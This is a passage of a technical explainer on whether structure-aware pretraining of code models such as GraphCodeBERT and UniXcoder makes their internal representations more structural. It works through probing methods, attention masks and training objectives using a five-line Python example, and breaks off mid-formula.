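# Whether structure-aware pretraining makes code representations more structural

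## What is code structure, and how does a probe look for it?

Structure-aware pretraining trains a neural network on the text of programs together with a tree or graph that a tool has derived from each one. The network either receives this structure as input or has to predict it, whereas a text-only model gets only sequences of symbols. Two well-known examples are GraphCodeBERT, which gets graphs showing where values come from, and UniXcoder, which gets syntax trees written out as token sequences. Both appeared between 2020 and 2022, and much larger general-purpose language models have since taken over most practical work on code. The older models are still useful for studying whether the added structure changes what a network encodes about a program or whether the network learns the same structure from text anyway, because researchers have compared them closely with related text-only models.

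### The structure of a five-line function

A small Python function will serve as the example throughout.

```python
def f(a, b):
    x = a
    if b > a:
        x = b
    return x
```

It returns the larger of its two arguments. A parser, the component of a compiler that checks grammar, turns this text into an abstract syntax tree (AST). At the top sits a node for the whole function definition. Below it hang the name `f`, a parameter list with `a` and `b`, and the function's body. The body has three children: an assignment (`x = a`), an if statement and a return statement. The if statement in turn has a comparison (`b > a`) and a small block of its own, which holds the second assignment (`x = b`). The symbols of the program are the leaves of the tree, and constructs such as "if statement" are the inner nodes. (Real parsers add a few wrapper nodes, which make no difference here.)

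Closeness in the tree is different from closeness in the text. The `a` at the end of line 2 and the `if` at the start of line 3 are next to each other in the text but four steps apart in the tree. The path goes up from `a` through the assignment to the function's body, then down through the if statement to `if`. The `x` and `b` on line 4 have an equals sign between them in the text but are only two steps apart in the tree, because they share a parent.

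The data-flow graph ignores grammar and records what *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) calls the relation of "where-the-value-comes-from". Each occurrence of a variable is a separate node, so the three `x`s in `f` are three nodes. An edge runs from one occurrence to another if the second takes its value from the first. The graph of `f` has nine nodes and eight edges. The parameter `a` supplies the `a` on lines 2 and 3, and the parameter `b` supplies the `b` on lines 3 and 4. The value passes from `a` to `x` on line 2 and from `b` to `x` on line 4. The last two edges run to the returned `x` from the `x`s on lines 2 and 4. The graph has to keep both because it is built without running the program, and either assignment may have been the last to run.

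The comparison on line 3 decides whether line 4 runs, so line 4 is control-dependent on line 3, even though no data flows from the comparison into `x`. The return statement runs whichever way the comparison comes out, so it is not control-dependent on line 3. Control dependence is narrower than control flow, which is the order in which statements can run. *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (2024) describes control flow as a third structural view of a program, alongside the syntax tree and data flow.

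These descriptions leave out a lot. Replacing `>` with `<` makes the function return the smaller argument instead of the larger, but the tree keeps its shape, the data-flow graph keeps its eight edges, and line 4 still depends on line 3. A network could encode all of this perfectly without encoding what `f` computes, so evidence that it encodes structure should not be taken as evidence that it understands the code.

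### From text to vectors

A model of this family first splits the text into tokens. The function `f` has 21, counting brackets, commas and colons. A longer name such as `getStatus` is usually split into several tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the relevant models. The vector combines an entry looked up for the token with an entry for its position, so at this point the vectors for the three `x`s differ only because of their positions.

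The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in CodeBERT, and each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors. These vectors are the model's representations. By the middle of the stack, the vector for the `x` on line 5 depends on the rest of the function, so it may contain information about the two assignments.

Information moves between tokens through attention. For a token *i*, the layer computes a query vector *q<sub>i</sub>*, and for every token *j*, a key vector *k<sub>j</sub>* and a value vector *v<sub>j</sub>*. The attention weight from *i* to *j* is exp(*q<sub>i</sub>*·*k<sub>j</sub>*/√*d*) divided by the sum of this quantity over all tokens, where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. Token *i* receives the average of the value vectors, weighted by these attention weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units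 called heads, and then applies a small network to each token separately.

The network is trained by masked language modelling, in which it predicts hidden tokens from the rest. Suppose the hidden token is the `x` after `return`. Grammar allows `a`, `b` or `x` there. Information in the vectors that both assignments fed `x` would help the network predict it, so the task can lead even a text-only model to encode data flow. But a simple rule of choosing the most recently assigned name would work nearly as well on this function, so correct predictions alone do not show what the vectors contain.

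Most of the later comparisons use CodeBERT, a text-only model, as their baseline. Feng, Guo and colleagues (*CodeBERT*, 2020) used the architecture of RoBERTa-base, an earlier model of English prose with 125 million parameters, and started from its trained weights. They trained CodeBERT on functions from public GitHub repositories in Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go, of which 2.1 million were paired with their documentation and 6.4 million had none. For masked language modelling, they hid 15% of the tokens in the pairs and trained the model to predict them. A second task, replaced token detection, could also use the unpaired functions. Simple statistical generators filled hidden positions with plausible tokens, and CodeBERT was trained to predict whether each token in the sequence was the original. Training ran for up to 100,000 steps of 2,048 examples each.

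CodeBERT never received a tree or a graph as input. Feng and colleagues did train one version on the syntax tree, flattened into a sequence by a fixed traversal, but this did not improve results on their text-generation tasks. They still named the tree as an attractive direction for later pretraining.

### Fitting a linear probe

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on the vectors a finished model produces. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison holds in one important respect, because training a probe changes only the probe's weights and leaves the model's weights frozen.

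Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, applied the method to data flow, among other properties, and their procedure carries over directly to `f`. An analysis tool first extracts the true data-flow edges from a large set of functions (theirs were 10,000 Java functions). The frozen model then processes each function, and the researchers save the token vectors at a given layer. For each pair of tokens they join the two vectors end to end. The two `x`s of lines 4 and 5 would give a pair with an edge; the `b` of line 3 and the returned `x` would give a pair without one. The probe computes

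*ŷ* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

where *h* is the joined vector, *W* and *b* are the weights to be fitted, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the possible labels. Its score is its accuracy on functions left out of the fitting. The whole procedure then starts again at the next layer. If the property belongs to an entire function, such as the depth of its syntax tree, Troshin and Chirkova average all the token vectors and fit the probe to the average.

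The probe is kept linear so that it can do very little by itself. With 1,536 inputs and three labels (no edge, or one of two kinds of edge), it has about 4,600 weights, and it can only add up weighted coordinates. If that is enough to find the edges, the vectors must encode them fairly directly. A large nonlinear probe might work out the edges from more basic information in the vectors, and its success would then be evidence more of the probe's ability than of what the vectors encode.

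Some researchers avoid fitting a classifier. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) uses DirectProbe, which groups a layer's vectors into clusters by label. In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (February 2026), Wu, Verma and colleagues used the same method to compare two code models with different architectures but similar sizes and equal amounts of training data. They asked whether two tokens share a parent in the syntax tree, how many steps separate them, and whether a data-flow edge joins them.

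### What a score means

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) asks whether a probe accuracy of 87.8% is high or low. Answering that requires a baseline, which is the score the probe would get on something less than the trained model.

The simplest baseline makes predictions without using the model. It can always give the most common answer, but a stronger baseline also uses simple features of the code. For the depth of the syntax tree, Troshin and Chirkova predict from the number of tokens alone, since longer functions tend to have deeper trees. For data flow, they predict the most frequent label for each pair of tokens. Two occurrences of the same name are more likely to be connected by an edge than two different names, so a probe that only recovers this pattern is not evidence that the model represents data flow.

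Another baseline probes the token vectors before they enter the first layer. Some of the syntax tree can be recovered from individual tokens, because a word like `return` occurs only in return statements. A further baseline probes a randomly initialised network, which mixes information between tokens but has not been trained. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) reports both baselines for a probe that predicts the whole syntax tree of Python functions. The paper scores the probe by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted tree nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes that the probe finds.

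| Input to the probe | F1, Python |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT's token vectors, before any layer | 0.357 |
| The same token vectors passed through random layers | 0.371 |
| Trained CodeBERT, best layer | 0.751 |

About half of CodeBERT's score, then, is available from the vocabulary. The other half is what training put into the layers.

Random networks do not always score so poorly. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, untrained layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed English sentence models for two kinds of grammatical tag. An untrained network scored only 3 percentage points below the best trained one on one kind and 8 points below on the other. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network fell below the simple rule of giving each word its most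 common tag. They attribute this to random layers preserving the identity of neighbouring words very well, which lets a probe with enough examples memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. They checked this by training probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the untrained network beat every trained one. Their probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which probably helped it to memorise. The tree-rebuilding probe is much more constrained and has a harder target.

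In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured memorisation directly. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it. The labels have no connection with grammar, so any success comes from memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random labels, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. Hewitt and Liang call this gap selectivity.

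Their most awkward finding for anyone comparing models is that accuracy and selectivity ranked two layers of the same network differently. The first layer had higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). A half-point difference in accuracy between CodeBERT and a structure-aware model could likewise arise because one model's vectors preserve token identity a little better. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) still recommended simple probes, control tasks, comparison with random representations, and repeated runs over different seeds and data splits.

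### Three things "more structural" could mean

The claim that one model's representations are more structural than another's has at least three readings, and they call for different experiments.

"More structural" could mean that a simple probe recovers structure more accurately from the model's vectors. For `f`, a linear probe would more reliably use the vectors of the returned `x` and the two earlier `x`s to find the two edges between them. We still have to specify which structure we mean, because training on data-flow graphs might well improve the probe's recovery of data flow but not of syntax trees. *What Do They Capture?* (2022) analyses CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT against the syntax tree only, and lists this as a limitation.

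"More structural" can also mean that the model's attention follows code structure more closely. The evidence is in the attention weights, such as whether the returned `x` puts much of its weight on the `x`s in lines 2 and 4, or whether tokens generally attend to others close to them in the tree. *CAT-probing* (2022) compares a matrix of attention scores with a matrix of distances between the same tokens, measured in a syntax tree with extra data-flow edges. A match would be evidence of where the model gathers its information, but it would not show what the resulting vectors retain. Barez and colleagues add that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

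The most demanding reading is that the model relies on structure when it computes its output. Testing this requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers take the direction *w* along which a probe detects the property and subtract it from the vector:

*h̃* = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

Researchers then let the model continue from the altered vector. If erasing the data-flow direction made CodeBERT fail to fill in `return x`, that would be evidence that the model relies on data-flow information, provided the erasure had not damaged anything else. An unchanged prediction would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may also store the same information elsewhere.

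One of these readings can be true when another is false. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), on code reasoning in language models, notes that even when an outside probe recovers information, the model's own remaining layers may not be able to decode it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared how well probes recover syntax from a range of language models with how well those models do on targeted tests of English grammar. It found no significant relation, even for phenomena such as subject–verb agreement, where one would expect syntax to matter most.

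Feng and colleagues also report a "probing" experiment for CodeBERT, but they use the word for a test of the model's predictions, with no probe fitted to its vectors. They hid `max` or `min` in a piece of code, left the documentation visible and had the model choose between the two. CodeBERT was right 85.7% of the time and RoBERTa 62.5%. The result doesn't show what structure the model's representations contain.

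Most of the evidence on structure-aware pretraining is about how accurately probes recover structure. Fewer studies examine attention, and fewer still test whether models rely on the structure. This may be partly because a probing study needs only released model weights, a parser and modest computing. Troshin and Chirkova report using a total of 20 GPU hours and 864 CPU hours.

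## How do GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder take in code structure?

CodeBERT's layers process a sequence of vectors, one for each token, so a network of this design can take in a tree or graph only if the structure is expressed in terms of such a sequence. GraphCodeBERT keeps the code unchanged and appends an item for each occurrence of a variable. The edges of the data-flow graph determine which of these items can attend to which. UniXcoder instead takes a longer version of the code, with extra symbols marking where each construct in the syntax tree begins and ends. Both models have the same number of layers as CodeBERT.

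### GraphCodeBERT's extra nodes

Guo and colleagues parse each function into a syntax tree with tree-sitter, an open-source parser. The leaves of the tree identify the variables, which become the nodes of the data-flow graph. For an assignment `x = expr`, an edge runs from every variable in `expr` to `x`. GraphCodeBERT never receives the tree. Guo and colleagues preferred data flow because it is simpler than the tree, has no deep hierarchy and adds less to the input. In their data, data-flow nodes made up 5% to 20% of all code tokens and nodes combined.

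The nine nodes for the running example `f` are *a*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *b*<sub>3</sub>, *a*<sub>3</sub>, *x*<sub>4</sub>, *b*<sub>4</sub> and *x*<sub>5</sub>. Each subscript gives the line on which the variable occurs, and *x*<sub>5</sub> is the returned `x`.

The model's input is a single sequence of a start marker, the function's comment, a separator, the code, another separator and finally the nodes. For `f`, the 21 code tokens come before the nine nodes. Pretraining allowed up to 512 tokens and 128 nodes.

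Each code token gets an embedding for its position, as in CodeBERT. All nodes share one special position embedding, which only marks them as nodes, so *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>4</sub> and *x*<sub>5</sub> enter the first layer as identical vectors. Only attention can make them different.

### Which nodes can attend to which

GraphCodeBERT adds a number *M<sub>ij</sub>* to the usual attention score from item *i* to item *j* before turning the scores into weights:

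weight<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(*q<sub>i</sub>*·*k<sub>j</sub>*/√*d* + *M<sub>ij</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> exp(*q<sub>i</sub>*·*k<sub>l</sub>*/√*d* + *M<sub>il</sub>*).

Every *M<sub>ij</sub>* is either 0, which changes nothing, or −∞, which makes the weight zero. Together these numbers form the mask matrix. *M<sub>ij</sub>* is 0 in the following cases and −∞ in all others:

- *i* is the start marker or a separator;
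- *i* and *j* are both tokens of the comment or the code;
- *i* and *j* are both nodes, and either they are the same node or the graph has an edge from *j* to *i*;
- one of them is a node and the other is the code token it came from.

(This follows the paper's prose. Its compact formula omits the link from a node to itself and does not make the direction of the edges clear.)

A node can therefore attend to the nodes that supply its value, but not to the nodes that it supplies. For `f`, the mask permits the following attention between nodes:

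| Node | Nodes it can attend to |
|---|---|
| *a*<sub>1</sub> | *a*<sub>1</sub> |
| *b*<sub>1</sub> | *b*<sub>1</sub> |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> |
| *a*<sub>2</sub> | *a*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub> |
| *b*<sub>3</sub> | *b*<sub>3</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub> |
| *a*<sub>3</sub> | *a*<sub>3</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub> |
| *x*<sub>4</sub> | *x*<sub>4</sub>, *b*<sub>4</sub> |
| *b*<sub>4</sub> | *b*<sub>4</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub> |
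| *x*<sub>5</sub> | *x*<sub>5</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>4</sub> |

That is 17 of the 81 possible pairs, made up of nine links from a node to itself and eight edges. Information moves along one edge per layer. After the first layer, *x*<sub>5</sub> can contain information from *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub>. After the second, it can also contain information from *a*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>4</sub>, and after the third, from the two parameters.

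The mask restricts only attention involving nodes. Code tokens still attend to each other as freely as in CodeBERT, so the `x` after `return` can attend to any token in the function, as well as to its own node, *x*<sub>5</sub>. Brackets, keywords and operators have no node, so they get no information directly from the graph. The graph thus adds a route for information, but the network can make little use of it, which is why the training tasks matter.

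### Recovering hidden edges

GraphCodeBERT starts from CodeBERT's trained weights, and its further training includes masked language modelling on 15% of the comment and code tokens. Guo and colleagues do not mention hiding the names of the corresponding nodes. If these stayed visible, the network could fill in a hidden `x` by copying the name from its node, which would make the task easier for variables than it was for CodeBERT.

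Two further tasks concern the graph, and training alternates between them, combining one or the other with masked language modelling at each step.

For edge prediction, the training procedure picks 20% of the nodes at random and sets the mask to −∞ for every edge that touches them. The model then has to recover the missing edges. Suppose *x*<sub>5</sub> is one of these nodes. It can no longer attend to *x*<sub>2</sub> or *x*<sub>4</sub>, but it can still attend to its own code token, so the evidence for the two missing edges has to come through the code tokens. This is a good reason to expect GraphCodeBERT's ordinary token vectors to encode data flow, because the task is easier if the vector for the last `x` already contains information about the two assignments.

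The model's estimate of the probability of an edge from node *i* to node *j* is

*p<sub>ij</sub>* = σ(*h<sub>i</sub>*·*h<sub>j</sub>*),

where *h<sub>i</sub>* and *h<sub>j</sub>* are the model's vectors for the two nodes and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

*L*<sub>edge</sub> = −Σ<sub>(*i*,*j*)∈*E<sub>c</sub>*</sub> [*y<sub>ij</sub>* log *p<sub>ij</sub>* + (1 − *y<sub>ij</sub>*) log(1 − *p<sub>ij</sub>*)].

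*y<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the pair is one of the hidden edges and 0 otherwise. The candidate set *E<sub>c</sub>* is drawn from the ordered pairs that include at least one of the chosen nodes, and most of these pairs are not edges. For example, only two of the 16 ordered pairs of *x*<sub>5</sub> with another node are edges, so a model that always predicted "no edge" would be right on 14 of them. Guo and colleagues prevent a model from scoring well this way by drawing equal numbers of edges and non-edges, which for *x*<sub>5</sub> means two of each.

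A network could do rather well on this loss for `f` just by comparing names. Six of the eight edges join two occurrences of the same name. Both edges into *x*<sub>5</sub> come from another `x`, while 12 of its 14 non-edges pair it with an `a` or a `b`. Comparing names would work less well on a long function that reuses the same variable many times, since most pairs of that variable's occurrences would have no edge between them.

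The dot product is also symmetric (*h<sub>i</sub>*·*h<sub>j</sub>* equals *h<sub>j</sub>*·*h<sub>i</sub>*), so the model has to give an edge from *x*<sub>2</sub> to *x*<sub>5</sub> the same probability as one from *x*<sub>5</sub> to *x*<sub>2</sub>. This task can therefore teach the model which occurrences are connected, but not which one supplies the value.

The dot product also differs from what a linear probe computes. Troshin and Chirkova's linear probe takes two joined vectors and adds a weighted sum of one vector's entries to a weighted sum of the other's, so it cannot multiply the two vectors together. GraphCodeBERT could therefore predict edges perfectly and still encode them in a form that this probe only partly detects.

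### Matching nodes to tokens

The other task, node alignment, hides a different set of links. The procedure again picks 20% of the nodes, but this time it blocks attention between each chosen node and its code token, in both directions. The model has to work out which token the node came from. The loss has the same form as before:

*L*<sub>align</sub> = −Σ<sub>(*i*,*j*)∈*E′<sub>c</sub>*</sub> [*y<sub>ij</sub>* log *p<sub>ij</sub>* + (1 − *y<sub>ij</sub>*) log(1 − *p<sub>ij</sub>*)],

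except that *i* is now a chosen node and *j* is a code token. The training procedure again balances correct and incorrect pairs.

*x*<sub>5</sub> has 21 candidate tokens, and the right one is the `x` after `return`. The name alone narrows the choice to three. To choose among those, the network has to use the graph, since the three `x` nodes started out identical. *x*<sub>5</sub> has edges from two other `x` nodes, whereas *x*<sub>2</sub> has an edge from an `a` and *x*<sub>4</sub> from a `b`. Guo and colleagues illustrate the task with almost the same case, a returned variable that takes its value from one of two earlier assignments.

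This loss compares a node's vector with a token's vector directly, so it pulls the final vector of the last `x` towards a vector that reflects where its value came from. Random sampling weakens this effect. *x*<sub>5</sub> has one correct pair, so only one incorrect pair is sampled for it, and just two of the 20 wrong tokens that could be drawn are another `x`. The network can therefore usually reject the wrong token by its name, without using the graph.

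### UniXcoder's flattened tree

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *UniXcoder*, started from the syntax tree and needed no special rules for attention between its nodes. They convert the tree into a sequence with a short recursive procedure:

```
flatten(node):
    if node is a leaf:
        write its text
    otherwise:
        write the node's name with the suffix "left"
        flatten each child, in order
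        write the node's name with the suffix "right"
```

Applied to the last line of `f`, the procedure starts at the return statement. This is an inner node, so the procedure writes an opening symbol. The first child is the leaf `return` and the second is the leaf `x`, so it writes the text of each. It then writes the closing symbol:

```
return_statement.left  return  x  return_statement.right
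```

Nested constructs produce nested pairs of symbols, like brackets. The if statement on lines 3 and 4 becomes:

```
if_statement.left  if
  comparison.left  b  >  a  comparison.right  :
  block.left
    assignment.left  x  =  b  assignment.right
  block.right
if_statement.right
```

(The line breaks and indentation are only for readability.) The model's vocabulary has 1,416 special entries for these opening and closing symbols, so the tokenizer does not split a name like `return_statement`.

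The closing symbols may look redundant, but they make the mapping one-to-one, which means that two different trees never produce the same sequence. Consider what happens without them. A pre-order traversal writes each node's name before its children and writes nothing afterwards. Now indent the last line of `f` by one more level:

```python
def f(a, b):
    x = a
    if b > a:
        x = b
        return x
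```

The function now returns `b` when `b` is larger and nothing useful otherwise. In the tree, the return statement has moved from the function's body into the if statement's block, but the pre-order sequence has not changed. In both versions, the assignment and then the return statement follow the block, and no symbol marks where the block ends. The sequence therefore gives a model no way to distinguish the two programs.

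The closing symbols distinguish the two programs. `block.right` and `if_statement.right` come before `return_statement.left` in the original but after `return_statement.right` in the altered version.

Guo and colleagues prove by induction on the depth of the tree that the sequence determines the tree. The first symbol identifies the root, and the symbols after it begin the leftmost subtree. That subtree ends at the closing symbol that matches its opening symbol, so the sequence fixes its boundaries. The same reasoning applies to the next subtree, and then inside each of them. When Guo and colleagues replaced this procedure for turning the tree into a sequence with a breadth-first or depth-first traversal, most of their downstream scores fell.

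### One network, three attention patterns

UniXcoder has three modes that share the same weights. A special token at the start of the input indicates the mode, and a mask of zeros and −∞ enforces it. Unlike GraphCodeBERT's mask, this one depends only on token order, not program structure.

In encoder mode, the mask contains only zeros, so every token can attend to every other, as in CodeBERT. This mode matters most for probing. In decoder mode, *M<sub>ij</sub>* is −∞ whenever *j* comes after *i*, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This suits code completion, where the rest of the program does not exist yet. In encoder–decoder mode, the sequence has a source and a target. Each source token can attend to the whole source, while each target token can attend to the whole source, itself and earlier target tokens.

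Each mode has its own training objective. The input for all of them is the function's comment and its flattened tree.

Encoder mode uses masked language modelling on 15% of the sequence, with the loss

*L*<sub>masked</sub> = −Σ log *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>* | *X*<sup>mask</sup>),

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens and *X*<sup>mask</sup> is the sequence with those tokens hidden. The symbols for inner nodes are part of the sequence, so the network sometimes has to predict those as well.

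Decoder mode uses left-to-right prediction, with the loss

*L*<sub>left-to-right</sub> = −Σ log *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

In this mode, the network must predict the tree one step at a time to predict the code. After `x = b` in `f`, for example, it must predict that the assignment, the block and the if statement close, in that order, and that a return statement opens.

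Encoder–decoder mode uses a denoising objective, in which the network has to write out stretches of the input that training has removed. An input of *n* tokens is divided by the procedure into max(⌊*nr*/*l*⌋, 1) chunks, with *r* = 15% and *l* = 5, and one span of between 1 and 9 tokens disappears from each chunk. The target *y* consists of the missing spans, each with a numbered marker in front, and the loss is

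*L*<sub>denoise</sub> = −Σ log *p*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *X*<sup>mask</sup>, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

A missing span can include parts of the tree as well as parts of the code.

### A vector for the whole function

Two more objectives train UniXcoder to represent an entire function as a single vector. The model encodes the flattened tree, then averages the final vectors of all the tokens (mean pooling) to get the vector *h̃<sub>i</sub>* for function *i*.

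The contrastive task passes the same function through the network twice. Dropout, which sets a random selection of values inside the network to zero during training, makes the two results *h̃<sub>i</sub>* and *h̃<sub>i</sub>*<sup>+</sup> slightly different. Training pulls them together and pushes *h̃<sub>i</sub>* away from the vectors of the other functions in the batch:

*L*<sub>contrast</sub> = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log [exp(cos(*h̃<sub>i</sub>*, *h̃<sub>i</sub>*<sup>+</sup>)/τ) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(cos(*h̃<sub>i</sub>*, *h̃<sub>j</sub>*<sup>+</sup>)/τ)].

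Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near vectors from distant ones. Any feature that separates one function from another can lower this loss, including the shape of the tree and the names of the variables, and the loss does not favour either.

In the comment-generation task, the network receives the flattened tree *X* and must write the function's comment *w*:

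*L*<sub>comment</sub> = −Σ log *p*(*w<sub>i</sub>* | *X*, *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

Half the time, training swaps the comment and the flattened tree, so the network has to write the tree from the comment. Guo and colleagues intended comment generation to bring the representations of different programming languages closer together, since a Java function and a Python function that do the same thing can have the same description.

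UniXcoder's tasks give it plenty of practice with trees, but none requires it to predict a tree from source tokens alone. When the tree is in the input, the network can usually read the structure from the surrounding symbols. For example, a hidden `return_statement.left` is easy to restore from the word `return` that follows it. GraphCodeBERT's edge prediction is closer to what a probe tests, because the network has to recover removed edges with the help of the code. GraphCodeBERT's training should therefore improve a probe's recovery of data flow more reliably than UniXcoder's training improves a probe's recovery of syntax.

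### Three related models

Several other models from 2021 combine the same kinds of input and training task in different ways. *SynCoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) takes as input the comment, the code and a depth-first listing of the syntax tree. Because such a listing can lose structure, the model is also trained to predict which pairs of tree nodes are joined by an edge, a task modelled on GraphCodeBERT's edge prediction.

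*TreeBERT* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) represents the syntax tree as a set of paths from the root to each leaf. The model is trained to generate the code from paths with some nodes hidden and to detect whether some nodes in a path have swapped places.

CodeT5 (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), from a different group, receives neither a tree nor a graph. Its code-specific tasks concern identifiers, the names of variables and functions. *INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023), a probing study of eight code models, describes these tasks as labelling which tokens are identifiers and restoring a snippet's identifiers after all of them have been hidden. *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* calls CodeT5 the first structure-aware encoder–decoder model, but the definition used here is narrower and requires a tree or a graph. CodeT5 remains in use, for example in *CodeT5-RNN* (2026), which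 takes its code representations from CodeT5's encoder.

### What the models receive after pretraining

In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task, UniXcoder receives only the leaves of the tree, which are the source tokens. Its developers did not want users to need a parser, because parsing takes time and the flattened tree made inputs 70% longer on average. For `f` the increase is even larger, from 21 tokens to 39, because the simplified tree has nine inner nodes and each adds two symbols.

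To prepare the model for this change, Guo and colleagues removed all the inner-node symbols from its input half the time during pretraining. UniXcoder was therefore also trained on plain code, but it can now use what it learned from the trees only through its weights, because the input no longer contains them. For example, the two versions of `f` with different indentation have the same 21 leaf tokens in the same order, so a leaf-only input that also lacks indentation does not distinguish them. Java does not have this problem because its braces are tokens.

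GraphCodeBERT, by contrast, keeps the data-flow graph in its input during fine-tuning. The input has up to 256 code tokens and 64 graph nodes for code search, and up to 512 tokens and 128 nodes for detecting functions that do the same thing. The scores in the GraphCodeBERT paper therefore come from a model that uses the graph.

The probing studies appear to have given the models only the text of the code. Troshin and Chirkova remove comments and line breaks, then pass each model its own token sequence, cut off at 512 tokens. They use data-flow edges only as answers for the probe to predict. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López and colleagues) defines the model as one that takes a sequence of code tokens and returns a vector for each. *INSPECT* passes tokenised Java methods through checkpoints downloaded from Hugging Face, and mentions GraphCodeBERT's nodes only as an input "during pre-training".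 None of these papers describes adding nodes or a graph-based mask.

In an earlier study that provided even less context, *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) used a probe to predict the type of syntax-tree node from a single code token. GraphCodeBERT scored lowest of their four models, and they suggested that it lacked the data-flow context it was trained with. That is plausible, but a single token also has no surrounding code, so the result is a poor test of how GraphCodeBERT handles a whole function.

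Text-only input is the fairer test of what a model encodes. If GraphCodeBERT received its data-flow nodes, its attention mask would already contain the edges that a data-flow probe is trained to predict, and a high score might only mean that the model had copied them. With text alone, GraphCodeBERT has to infer the edges from the code, as CodeBERT does.

The disadvantage of leaving out the nodes is that the input no longer matches GraphCodeBERT's pretraining, since the paper describes no pretraining step without them. The mismatch is probably mild. In `f`, 12 of the 21 code tokens have no node and never attended to one directly. Each of the other nine loses only its own node and can still attend to all the code. Still, a low score on text alone would not show that GraphCodeBERT fails to use data flow when it has the graph. Text-only use is also easy and probably common. Hugging Face's *GraphCodeBERT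 model* page lists a limit of 512 tokens and gives no instructions for supplying nodes, and it recorded about 320,000 downloads in one month in mid-2026.

The choice of checkpoint is a more serious problem for UniXcoder, which was pretrained in several stages. The first stage used ordinary web text for 500,000 steps, and the next used 4.1 million functions without comments for 200,000 steps. Both used only the masked, left-to-right and denoising objectives. The last stage, of 100,000 steps, added the contrastive and comment-generation tasks and used what the UniXcoder paper calls "multi-modal" data, meaning code together with its comments and syntax trees.

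*INSPECT* probed a UniXcoder checkpoint called "unimodal" because it gave better results on all the paper's tasks. The name suggests that this checkpoint dates from before the last stage of pretraining. If so, it never had the contrastive or comment-generation training, and it may never have received a syntax tree, although *INSPECT* describes UniXcoder as pretrained on flattened trees. The paper's UniXcoder scores are therefore doubtful evidence about the effect of training on trees.

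## Can more of the syntax tree be recovered from structure-trained models?

In 2022, two groups tried to recover a program's syntax tree from the token vectors of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues tried to recover the distances between tokens in the tree. Hernández López and colleagues tried to rebuild the whole tree, including its labels, with a method called AST-Probe. Both groups got slightly higher scores from GraphCodeBERT, but only Wan and colleagues took this as evidence that adding structure to pretraining helps.

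### Distances between tokens

Wan and colleagues adapted a probe that Hewitt and Manning had devised for English sentences in 2019. It consists of a single matrix *B*, which turns each token's vector *h<sub>i</sub>* into a new vector *Bh<sub>i</sub>*. The squared distance between two of the new vectors is

*d<sub>B</sub>*(*h<sub>i</sub>*, *h<sub>j</sub>*)² = (*B*(*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>*))<sup>T</sup> (*B*(*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>*)),

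and training adjusts *B* until this number is as close as possible to the number of steps between the two tokens in the tree. In the running example `f`, the `x` and `b` on line 4 are two steps apart, so their new vectors should be √2, or about 1.41, apart. The `a` at the end of line 2 and the `if` on line 3 are four steps apart, so theirs should be 2 apart.

The probe uses squared distances because they can match the distances in any tree exactly. To see why, suppose each edge has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each node is placed by starting at the root and moving one unit in the direction of each edge on the way down. The positions of two nodes then differ only by the edges on the path between them. For the `x` and `b` on line 4, these are the two edges below the assignment, so the squared distance is 1² + 1² = 2. A trained model's vectors may not be arranged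 this way, so the probe measures how close a linear map can bring them to this arrangement.

The loss is

min<sub>*B*</sub> Σ<sub>*c*</sub> (1/|*c*|²) Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> | *d<sub>T</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>*, *w<sub>j</sub>*) − *d<sub>B</sub>*(*h<sub>i</sub>*, *h<sub>j</sub>*)² |,

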